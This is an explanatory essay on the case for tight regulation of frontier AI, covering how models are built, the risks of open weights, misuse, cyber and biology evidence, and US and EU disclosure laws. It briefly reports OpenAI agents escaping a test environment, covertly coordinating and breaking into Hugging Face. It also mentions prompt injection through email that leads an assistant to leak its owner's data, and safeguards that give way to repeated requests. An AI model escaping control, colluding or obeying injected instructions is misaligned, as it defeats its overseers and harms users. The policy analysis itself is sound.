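# The case for tight regulation of powerful AI, and how it differs from pause advocacy and succession

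## What is being regulated and who is arguing about it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A single one can draft a contract, write software and answer graduate-level chemistry questions. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them. Since ChatGPT made the technology famous in late 2022, governments, companies and researchers have argued over how strictly the law should control it. Many people who study the dangers of AI want rules as strict as those for aircraft or medicines, because they think a badly built or misused model could kill a great many people. Others would halt development, others would rely mostly on existing law, and a few would accept AI replacing humanity. The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it depends on how these models are made and how they spread.

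### How developers build a frontier model

Developers train a frontier model rather than writing it line by line. Its core is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength expressed as a number, and these numbers are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples, such as text and pictures from across the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they do not. Much of a model's tendency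 to follow instructions, and to refuse dangerous ones, comes from this stage. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

The method makes the product hard to certify, because engineers can read every weight in a finished model and still not know how it will behave in a situation nobody has tried. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI system to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system went to the old spot instead of to the coin. It had learned to reach a location, and its performance in training had not revealed the difference.

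A law also has to define which models it covers. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For most of the past decade, more compute meant a more capable model, but by 2025 gains came increasingly from post-training and from letting a model work longer on each question. Developers can also train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", a technique called distillation. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. A model can therefore fall below a compute threshold and still have much of the ability of a model above it.

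### Why nobody can recall a copied model

The weights of a finished model are data, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers reach the model through a website or a programming interface. These developers can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, repair a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download. This lets outside researchers examine the model, hospitals run it without sending patient records to another company, and small firms adapt it to languages that larger developers neglect.

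Publication is also irreversible. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but they cannot delete copies that people have already stored. Someone with a copy can retrain it to remove its refusals, and the original developer cannot force anyone to install a fix. If a closed model were stolen, that could not be undone either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, though some research suggests that AI data centres could not withstand the best-resourced attackers. The problem extends to recent, capable models, since the best open-weight models at that time trailed the best closed ones by roughly a year. A regulator who finds a fault in a published model cannot withdraw every copy from use the way an aviation regulator can ground a fleet.

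### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot produces text for a person to act on, while an AI agent plans and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. The underlying model may be the same, but an agent also has software around it, called scaffolding, that gives the model a memory, a web browser or control of a computer and runs it in a loop. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to propose the next step. Researchers estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

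The danger an agent poses depends heavily on what people connect it to. An agent with permission to rent servers and run code can do damage that a customer-service bot cannot, even if the two have the same weights. A rule based only on the model will not account for this difference.

### Misuse, loss of control and superintelligence

Misuse means people using an AI system for a harmful purpose. In late 2025 hackers allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, a coding agent from the American company Anthropic, in cyberattacks. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, raised the case in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with the AI news site Transformer. He complained that the models' usefulness to hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such attacks. Biological weapons are a graver worry. In 2025 several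 developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating in a supposedly secure internal environment got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the agents had been communicating and collaborating before the attack.

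Whether the July incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Its contributors, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time could not cause this. The July incident does not meet that definition, because people stopped it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, uses a broader definition in its study of the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026): humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. It also gave a more mundane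 explanation, that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and it did not predict a severe loss of control. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, so the two sources are not independent.

Much of the argument concerns systems that do not yet exist. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Many people expect it to arrive through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which build better ones in turn. In the full form, this happens with little or no human involvement. Haggstrom traces the idea to the mathematicians I. J. Good in the 1960s and Ray Solomonoff in the 1980s in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*. A partial form already exists, since AI writes a substantial share of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI. In June 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that the feedback loop could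 take hold within a few years.

Governments care about this prospect because, if AI systems do the research, a developer that is slightly ahead could pull away until nobody can catch up. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues find that this belief underlies the view that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest. They find the same expectation of rapid progress among people who predict human extinction, but the two groups disagree about whether anyone could control such a system. (Amadori and Miotti, two of the paper's four authors, work for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence.) Some experts use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses the brightest human minds and others for AI that surpasses all of humanity combined, so a law against building it would cover different things under each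 definition.

### The AI safety community

The AI safety community is a loose network of people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and work to prevent one. It includes academic and independent researchers, third-party model evaluators such as METR, institutes such as the Center for AI Safety, campaign groups such as PauseAI, and staff at AI companies.

The AI safety movement has its roots in technological optimism. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces it to a 1990s mailing list where a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky urged the world to reach superhuman AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky later reversed course and now wants development shut down. His writing gave rise to the online forum LessWrong. The movement also grew out of effective altruism, which tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good, and was supported by effective altruism's largest funder, Open Philanthropy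 (now Coefficient Giving), which has put more than $530 million into work on AI risk.

Money and personal ties connect this network to the companies that regulation would bind. Seven senior employees left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leadership on safety. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic. His stake, worth more than $500 million, was reportedly moved into a separate nonprofit vehicle in 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to one of Anthropic's founders, joined Anthropic in 2025. Justen, whose employer takes money from Coefficient Giving, describes Anthropic as a flashpoint. People close to Yudkowsky tend to see the company as hypocritical for speeding up the danger it warns of, while many around Open Philanthropy see it as a cautious developer that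 can do safety research at the frontier and raise the alarm if something goes wrong.

Many people outside the AI safety community also favour far-reaching regulation, including many critics of biased lending software and of chatbots that invent facts. Haggstrom argues that these critics think AI is dangerous because it is too stupid, while the safety community fears that it is becoming too smart. Haggstrom shares the latter fear and once hoped the two groups could work together, but has grown less confident that this is realistic.

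### Tegmark's two camps

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, divided the community into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025). The first camp wants to race to superintelligence safely. Its members typically hold that someone will build it anyway, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and that their own company or country should be first. The second camp does not want to race, because its members expect the result to be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal.

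Tegmark says the racers tend to favour self-regulation and voluntary commitments, while their opponents tend to favour binding standards like those of the FDA, the US medicines regulator. The FDA keeps a drug off the market until it has gone through clinical trials and independent experts have approved it. He expects such standards to produce powerful AI tools, meaning systems that people direct and can correct or switch off. Superintelligence would not be allowed until someone could show that it met the standards, and he leaves open whether anyone ever could.

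Tegmark sides firmly with the camp that opposes racing. His post urges readers to sign a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and he bases his account of who believes what on his own experience. His most concrete evidence is that he invited the chief executives of all the US frontier companies to sign and none did, although Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk. He concedes that a person's employer does not determine which camp they belong to, since someone at a top company told him that only fear for his career kept him from signing.

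Several readers objected to the sorting. An OpenAI employee agreed that AI needs thoughtful regulation but would not sign, saying that superintelligence has no agreed definition and that a prohibition would probably push development into secrecy. A reader who leaned towards racing wrote that advocates of a worldwide ban had not worked out how to get hostile states to agree, and would have taken a limited treaty modelled on nuclear arms control more seriously. Another reply to *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* described a position that fits neither side: trying for global coordination, investing in safety in case that fails, and not expecting a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a separate post, called the framing counterproductive. Others pointed out that it groups people who would never build superintelligence with people who would build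 it once it was safe. Defenders answered that both want the same thing for now.

Someone can want binding rules for frontier models and also want their own country to keep building them, so Tegmark's division of people by their views on racing is a poor guide to who supports enforceable law.

### What two small polls found

There are few figures on where the community stands. In August 2025, before Tegmark's post, Denkenberger (2025), in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to place themselves on a 21-step scale from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that equals people at nearly all intellectual tasks). Thirty-nine voted. Going by the published percentages, five chose never building AGI (13%), ten a pause now in some form (26%), eight a pause if a particular event or threshold arrives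 (21%) and twelve some other regulation (31%). Two were neutral and two wanted to speed up development in a safer American laboratory (5% each). When Tegmark's post reached the same forum, a commenter quoted these results to dispute the charge that effective altruists mostly side with the racers.

These poll results are only weak evidence. Denkenberger warned that the voters were a tiny and possibly biased sample, and a poll of forum readers cannot show what funders or company executives think. The scale also doesn't clearly separate regulating AI from stopping it. Its middle steps include a company's own safety policy, a California liability bill, a ban on AI agents and regulation heavy enough to make progress very slow, and a vote for "other regulation" could mean any of these. A second question, with 27 votes, makes the results harder to interpret, because roughly 70% thought it acceptable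 to work at an AI company in some capacity, and about half of those accepted work on making models more capable.

In *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, a companion exercise on LessWrong, about 30 voters approved or rejected each option separately. An immediate pause drew the strongest support if the whole world joined, and almost none if one country acted alone. Voters strongly opposed never building AGI.

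### Four positions

The policy argument, inside the community and beyond it, runs between four positions.

- Tight regulation: companies may build and sell frontier models, but only under binding safety rules that a public authority can enforce by stopping a model.
- Pause advocacy: development beyond some level of capability should stop, either for a time or until the world meets stated conditions.
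- Succession: it is acceptable or good for AI to take over humanity's place as the leading intelligence.
- Light-touch regulation: existing law, rules on particular uses and private checks should do most of the work.

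## The case for tight regulation

Supporters of tight regulation want a public authority to approve frontier models before release, as it does aircraft and medicines. They make five claims:

- Frontier models can do very large harm, up to killing many people.
- Much of the harm would fall on outsiders, who neither built the model nor bought it.
- Competition punishes a developer that spends time and money on safety while its rivals do not.
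- Once a developer has released a model, nobody may be able to recall it.
- The law already demands approval before use for other technologies with these features.

The position in its present form goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Others had already proposed licensing AI. The paper quotes a call for it from Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, and cites a January 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans backed a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance. The paper added an explanation of why frontier models in particular escape ordinary regulation.

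### Which claims the conclusion needs

The case for tight regulation depends on the claim that powerful AI could cause large-scale harm. A product that could do no worse than give an embarrassing answer would not need an aviation-style authority. Supporters also argue that AI can harm people who did not choose it, so buyers' own caution is not enough. An airline that distrusts an engine can buy another, but patients whose hospital shuts down after a cyberattack never chose the model that the hackers used.

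Even a company without rivals would skimp on safety if other people bore most of the damage, so competition matters less to the argument than it may seem. Competition is mainly a reason to doubt voluntary promises, since a developer that keeps its word can lose customers to one that does not.

AI models that are hard to recall should need approval before release. Fines and lawsuits work tolerably well when a company can stop selling a product after the first accident, but badly when copies keep circulating. A developer can withdraw a closed model, so the case for approving it in advance depends on the harm being too quick or too large to put right afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues want to regulate only models that could do harm of that kind.

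Anyone who accepts approval for airliners but rejects it for frontier models needs to explain the difference. The precedent of aircraft and medicines doesn't prove the case for regulating AI by itself, because a society might be regulating those badly. Supporters also assume, not always explicitly, that examiners can tell a dangerous model from a safe one and that the authority will do less damage than it prevents.

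The case for regulation holds even if AI is more than a tool. A regulator grounds an aircraft because of what it could do to people, and a model pursuing its own goal could harm outsiders just as a misused one could. Anderljung and colleagues list evading human control among the dangerous capabilities, along with helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. If models slip out of control, the case for binding rules gets stronger, but a check before sale may come too late, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The 2023 paper raises the possibility of requiring licences for development as well as release, partly because developers can use models internally, and thieves can steal them, before any sale. It cites as a precedent the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs in the United States before anyone may test it.

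### Why a firm would skip a worthwhile precaution

Some invented figures make the claim about outsiders more exact. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion is about to release a model with a 0.5% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is the probability multiplied by the damage, or $50 billion. But courts could take at most the $1 trillion the firm is worth, so its expected liability is 0.5% of that, or $5 billion. Now suppose a precaution costing $5 billion would halve the risk.

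| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $25 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Saving | $25 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Cost of the precaution | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Net result | gain of $20 billion | loss of $2.5 billion |

The precaution is a bargain for society, and a firm that cares only about money does not buy it.

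More generally, let p be the probability of disaster, H the harm, W the value of the firm and r the fraction by which a precaution cuts the risk. Society gains if the precaution costs less than r × p × H, but the firm gains only if it costs less than r × p × W. The firm will not pay for a precaution whose cost falls between the two, even though society would benefit. In the example, that range is $2.5 billion to $25 billion. The example also overstates the firm's incentive to take precautions, because it assumes that victims always win in court. If they won only half the time, the firm would pay no more than $1.25 billion.

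The result depends heavily on the chance of disaster. With these costs, society gains from the precaution if that chance is above 0.1%, while the firm gains only if it is above 1%. Someone who puts the chance at 0.01% should reject this precaution. The calculation also leaves out some motives that real firms have, such as protecting their reputation and their own staff. The gap between the two thresholds supports some kind of public intervention, but not approval in particular, since compulsory insurance or a tax on risk could in principle narrow it too.

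Competition increases the loss from taking a precaution. If the precaution also delayed the release by three months, and competitors took $10 billion of business in that time, the careful firm would be $12.5 billion worse off instead of $2.5 billion. A rule that bound every firm would prevent most of the $10 billion loss, because competitors would have to wait too.

### Why rules on particular uses miss the problem

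Many AI rules apply to particular settings, such as policing or running power stations. Anderljung and colleagues argued that these rules do not address some of the most serious risks, and they named three problems: unexpected capabilities, misuse after deployment, and proliferation.

Developers cannot foresee everything a model will be able to do. Overall performance improves smoothly as they add computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have appeared suddenly, though some researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. Testers cannot try every task. Abilities also grow after release, when customers retrain a model on their own data, connect it to other software or find a better way of asking. Users found that telling a model to reason step by step could significantly improve its answers. A regulator that supervises only hospitals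 and banks will not reach a criminal who discovers an ability nobody knew about.

Even a known danger is hard to control once a model is in use. Users keep finding wordings that get around a model's refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant to send its owner's data to the attacker. Better training may reduce these failures, but it can't change the fact that the same skill is harmless or harmful depending on who uses it. A model that writes good advertisements can also write good propaganda, and nearly every attempt to block the harmful use interferes with the harmless one.

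Both problems are harder to fix once a model spreads. Running a frontier model costs far less than training one, so many more people can misuse a model than could build it. In February 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for access. Within a week, users had posted its weights on several websites.

More recent measurements suggest that dangerous abilities are spreading faster, at least in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compares open-weight and closed models on cyberattack exercises. It estimates that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, trails closed models by four to seven months. The gap was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Safeguards hardly slowed the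 testers. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, refused a task, it complied after they repeated the request a few times. The comparison covers only hacking, and it cannot show whether open-weight models will match the large jump that closed models made in spring 2026.

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models then on the market could be excessive, because none appeared dangerous enough to justify it. They said licences might become warranted if later models posed a severe risk to public safety. Whether their argument supports licensing now therefore depends on evidence that has emerged since.

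### What Claude Mythos Preview and its successors can do

The strongest evidence concerns hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could start repairing important software before similar models became widely available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's own tests, in which the model had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, whereas the company's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

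Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find ways to take over a computer remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning. The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, during a search that cost less than $20,000. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this. The abilities came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, the kind of surprise the 2023 paper warned about. These are Anthropic's claims about its own product, and outsiders could check few of them at the time because more than 99% of the flaws were unrepaired and Anthropic kept the details secret.

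AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* provided a check from outside the company. The model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network in which a full takeover required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also solved a second simulation, which focused on computers that control industrial equipment, in three of ten. Neither network had anyone defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

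AISI then built Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, while their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

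Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reservations about the test. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

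Together, the tests show that frontier models can break into some networks cheaply and without human help, but not that they can kill large numbers of people, which the comparison with aircraft requires. A cyberattack would have to kill through power, water or medical systems, and simulations without defenders are weak evidence that models could attack those successfully. Defenders can also use the same models. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, as they did from earlier tools that search for flaws automatically, but think the transition may be rough.

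Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview also bears on the claim about competition. The company presumably lost some sales, but within weeks OpenAI had a model, GPT-5.5, that solved AISI's 32-step attack as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had. The length of defenders' head start therefore depended on what other developers chose to do.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

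A biological weapon could kill on the scale that supporters of approval have in mind, but the evidence that AI would help someone build one is weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

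Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't prove AI had no effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

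The trial's design suits the question a regulator has to answer. Anderljung and colleagues count a capability as dangerous only if it significantly raises the risk above what people could do without the model, and the internet-only group provides that baseline. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which makes a real attack look easier than it would be. But the trial may also understate the danger, because it did not include trained biologists, who can recognise a model's mistakes, and it used models released no later than August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and it does not show what the models of late 2026 can do for a novice.

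A supporter of approval can fairly answer that a rule against rare disasters does not require proof that a disaster is likely. In the invented example, any chance above one in a thousand was enough. But the trial does not measure the real chance, so two people who accept all of its results can still disagree about the law because they started with different guesses about it.

### Amodei's change of position

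In June 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for binding regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, after several years of asking for less. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He says Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy showed that with a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the effort can go to things that matter very little. So the company supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

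Mythos Preview is his main reason for going further. He now compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but "capable of killing large numbers of people if designed or operated poorly". He wants mandatory outside testing and a government power to block a model, limited to four kinds of risk, including loss of control. His comparison with aircraft therefore does not depend on AI remaining a tool.

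He also thinks the comparison may stop fitting, perhaps soon. The most powerful systems could come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material, a threat to humanity as a whole, and would then need harsher rules. He is particularly worried about biology, because attackers there have a strong advantage over defenders. He declines to propose those rules yet because he thinks rules written too early miss their target.

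Waiting in this way is hard to reconcile with the rest of Amodei's essay. He also argues that Congress can take several years to act while models change in months, and he fears that the policy response is already at least a year behind. Waiting for evidence was defensible for hacking, because companies can repair their software after a warning. But if the first clear sign of a nuclear-scale danger is an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded, a law passed afterwards will not recover those copies.

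Amodei has a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic sells frontier models, and his main evidence of their power is one of its own products, so his argument also advertises it. Testing and security rules generally burden large companies less than small challengers, and they could be hardest on developers who publish their weights and compete with Anthropic on price. Anderljung and colleagues warned that regulation can strengthen established firms. However, the rules Amodei proposes would let a government block Anthropic's own models. His interest is a reason to look for independent evidence. AISI's tests largely confirm his claims about hacking, but they provide no support for his belief that biological risks and serious loss of control may soon follow.

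### What approval achieved in aviation and medicine

The clearest success of tight regulation comes from medicine. In the late 1950s a German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept refusing to approve it in the United States without better safety data, and the country had only a small number of cases. Comparable countries sold the drug in the same years, so the refusal almost certainly accounts for much of the difference.

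Aviation has an excellent safety record, but nearly every country certifies its aircraft, so there is no such natural comparison. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a large US passenger airline killed more than one person. Certification deserves some of the credit, along with better engines, better navigation, crew training and the practice of investigating every crash.

Approval has also failed in both aviation and medicine. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator that Amodei takes as his model, certified Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the work to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people before regulators around the world grounded the fleet. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Withdrawing the products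 limited the damage each time. An authority that wrongly approved publishing a model's weights could not withdraw them, so it would have good reason to set a higher standard for publishing a model than for offering it through the developer's servers.

The good record also comes with delays. Amodei complains that medicines typically spend seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he wants faster routes for them in the same essay where he asks for an approval system for AI.

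### Where the comparison breaks down

An aircraft has a defined job, and a medicine is meant for a stated illness at a stated dose, so examiners know roughly what to test. But people use a frontier model for almost anything. Amodei's restriction to four risks makes testing more manageable, but approval would mean only that a model had shown no sign of those four dangers, which is a much narrower finding than the one needed to certify an airliner.

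Aircraft examiners can assume that the pilot wants to land safely, but some users of a frontier model will try to defeat its safeguards, and they can try as often as they like. Drug regulators have faced a similar problem. The FDA approved the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1995 with a label suggesting that the tablet's slow release would make abuse less likely, but users defeated the mechanism by crushing the tablets. Testing a model only with cooperative users would repeat that mistake, so examiners would have to attack the model themselves and keep doing so as new tricks appeared.

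The speed of AI development may be the hardest difference to accommodate. An aircraft design can stay in service for decades. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models improved faster than both trends. If an examiner took a year to assess a model, its developer would have replaced it before the examiner finished. Approval would also need frequent renewal, because a model can gain abilities after it passes. Anderljung and colleagues suggested repeating a lighter risk assessment about every three months and before any large update.

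## Disclosure laws in force and the developers they cover

The main laws on frontier models in the United States and Europe let developers release models without prior approval. The American laws require developers to publish a document describing how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have been enacted but take effect in January 2027. The EU AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, goes further than the American laws by also requiring developers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce the risks they find.

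| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations in training | Same as California | Same as California | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | Over $500 million a year | Same as California | Same as California | None |
| What developers publish | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | Same as California | Same as California, plus audit findings | Summary of training data; most safety documents go to the regulator |
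| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | "Without undue delay" |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle severe risks | No provision | Same as California | General EU whistleblower directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
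| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

### The three state laws

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they decide whether a model is dangerous, what they do about the danger, how they guard unreleased weights and how they control models that their own staff use. They must also send the state a summary of any risk assessments of their internal use of models, normally every three months.

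All three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. These laws do not cover biased lending software or chatbots that invent facts.

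The company, not the state, decides what to promise in its framework, and California can then seek a fine of up to $1 million each time the company breaks those promises. A vague framework is therefore safer for the company than a specific one, because it is harder to break. The maximum fine is also small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the section on fines applies only to large ones.

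New York's legislators copied most of California's text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no whistleblower section, but it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements by regulation. It also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. Developers that do not file face a fine of $1,000 a day.

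The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an audit requirement. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to check whether they have obeyed the law, including the duty to follow their own framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that the three laws together set a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as everywhere else.

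### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU applies its strictest model rules to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a regulator inside the European Commission. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The systemic risks in the Code include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

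The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now demand documents, get access to a model for evaluation, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, hundreds of times the most a state could seek for one violation. The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, also lists model recalls as a possible measure in *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

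The EU law comes closer to tight regulation than the state laws do because it allows regulators to stop a model by ordering a recall. But the AI Office would act after release, when it would be too late to recall published weights.

According to Digital Policy Alert, the Council of the EU adopted a revision of the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, on 29 June 2026. The revision postponed the main requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, but the duties for general-purpose models stayed on their original timetable, according to National Law Review. It also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

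### Why lawmakers began with disclosure

California first tried a stronger bill, SB 1047 (2024), which would have required safety plans and imposed a legal duty to take reasonable care against mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The state's attorney general could have sued for damages. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts that he then convened a group of experts to design a different policy, and SB 53 followed from their work.

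Other bills fared similarly. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. Advocates who wanted some law soon therefore had good reason to ask for disclosure requirements.

There was also an argument for disclosure on the merits, which was that if nobody knows which dangers will appear, a legislature can at least make sure the public finds out about them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to build evidence for later rules without halting the technology's development. California's legislators noted that the leading companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not every developer reported enough.

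Disclosure rules also suit companies that already disclose, because the rules add little to their costs. Anthropic backed these rules, though Amodei now wants regulation to go further.

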